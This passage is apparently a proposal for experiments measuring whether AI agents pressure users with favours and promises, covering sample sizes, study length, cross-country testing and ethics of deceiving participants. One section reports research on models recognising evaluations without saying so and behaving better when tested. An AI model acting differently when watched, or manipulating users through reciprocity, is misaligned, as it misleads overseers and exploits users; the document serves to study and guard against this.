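The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect that researchers want to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size), a standard formula is:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of people who agree when the agent doesn't use the tactic, and p₂ is the share who agree when it does. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% takes 354 people per group. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations, uses a slightly different version of the formula, which gives 356.

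| Agree without the tactic | Agree with the tactic | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 354 |
| 30% | 35% | 1,374 |
| 10% | 16% | 490 |
| 5% | 8% | 1,057 |

Halving the effect from 10 points to 5 nearly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Salvi and colleagues aimed for 400 people per group to detect a difference of about 10 points, which is enough whatever the starting rate. With five groups of that size, the experiment proposed here would need 2,000 people. A large company could afford that, but the experiment would still be too small to detect many of the weaker effects found in experiments between people.

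### Agents that recognise a test

In part one, an agent that realises it is being tested may behave better than it does with customers. Researchers often check for this by counting how often a model mentions being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 recognised tests in 45.5% of cases, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, yet the rate of unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

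Examining a model's internal activity doesn't yet solve the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied had different internal activity on test prompts than on ordinary ones. But after Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a symbol to its answer when it recognised a test, none of the methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal activity.

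Ahlqvist and colleagues treat how often a model mentions unprompted that it is being tested as a lower bound on its awareness. They treat its ability to identify tests when asked as closer to an upper bound. They showed models pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which looked more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the test about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 10% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 1%. Revising each simulated message with feedback from the model under test raised these rates to 26% and 6%.

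Tests of favours and promises may be easier to disguise than most safety tests because they can use ordinary tasks, such as writing a letter. Souly and colleagues found that models could barely distinguish real coding sessions from simulations of the same ordinary tasks, but recognised sabotage scenarios much more easily. Researchers could make the test more realistic by starting from conversations that users have donated and simulating only the next few messages, an approach similar to that of *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026). The agent could then refer to real help and real promises.

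It is unclear how much an agent's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Some experiments reviewed by Donnelly and colleagues found clear effects on safety-related behaviour, while others found small ones. As a rough check, researchers could ask the agent after each conversation whether it was a test, then compare how often it used a tactic in the conversations it thought were tests and those it thought were real. A lower rate in the recognised tests would suggest that the overall rate is too low, though an answer given afterwards can't prove what the agent recognised at the time.

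### Longer relationships and other countries

A single session may also miss how people respond to an agent they know well. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites evidence that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular use to form. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people became more attached to relationship-seeking AI over four weeks but found it less appealing. A test on the first day would therefore measure people's response when the agent is most appealing but before they have become attached to it.

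To find out whether a tactic gets stronger over time, researchers could randomly assign people to receive the final offer on the first day or after four weeks, with or without the tactic. This takes many more participants. If the tactic had no effect on the first day but raised agreement from 30% to 40% after four weeks, detecting that change in the effect would require about 680 people in each of the four groups. The total would be more than 2,700, before allowing for dropouts.

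The differences in DeepMind's experiments make it advisable to test agents in two countries, but the results must be comparable. Translating the test accurately is not enough, because people in the two countries may disagree about whether an unrequested CV is a favour, a normal part of the service or an insult. A small pilot study in each country could ask people what, if anything, they would feel they owed the agent.

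### Deceiving the participants

Telling people that a study is about pressure from favours would put them on guard and could remove the effect. But hiding the purpose means using the tactic on people who haven't knowingly agreed to it, which causes the process harm the research is meant to prevent. An ethics board should therefore review part two. Part one avoids the problem if all users are simulated.

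Researchers have limited the deception in several ways. Zhan and colleagues first told participants only that the study was about their experience of talking to a chatbot. Afterwards they explained the full purpose and let people withdraw their data without penalty. Salvi and colleagues recruited people who had already agreed to take part in studies involving deception. Akbulut and colleagues invented the charities and products in their experiments, then required participants to pass a quiz on the explanation at the end. Passing a quiz is better evidence that people understood the explanation than being shown a page they can skip.

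Each precaution has a drawback. People who agree in advance to deception may be more suspicious than ordinary users, so the measured effect could be too small. Invented products protect participants from buying something harmful, but they make the decision less realistic. The best way to limit financial harm is probably to make only the final choice count, as Salvi and colleagues did by basing each person's bonus on what they chose after the explanation. Participants can then reverse a purchase that the tactic led them to make.

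Long studies are harder to justify. Encouraging a lonely person to grow attached to an agent for four weeks, then using that attachment to sell them something, could cause distress that explaining the study afterwards doesn't undo. If a product already appeals to favours or promises, its company could instead remove those appeals for a randomly chosen group of users and compare their purchases with everyone else's. This would show whether the appeals increase purchases, and the users in that group would face less pressure than before. The company would still need to protect users' data and stop the experiment early if the appeals proved harmful to those still receiving them.
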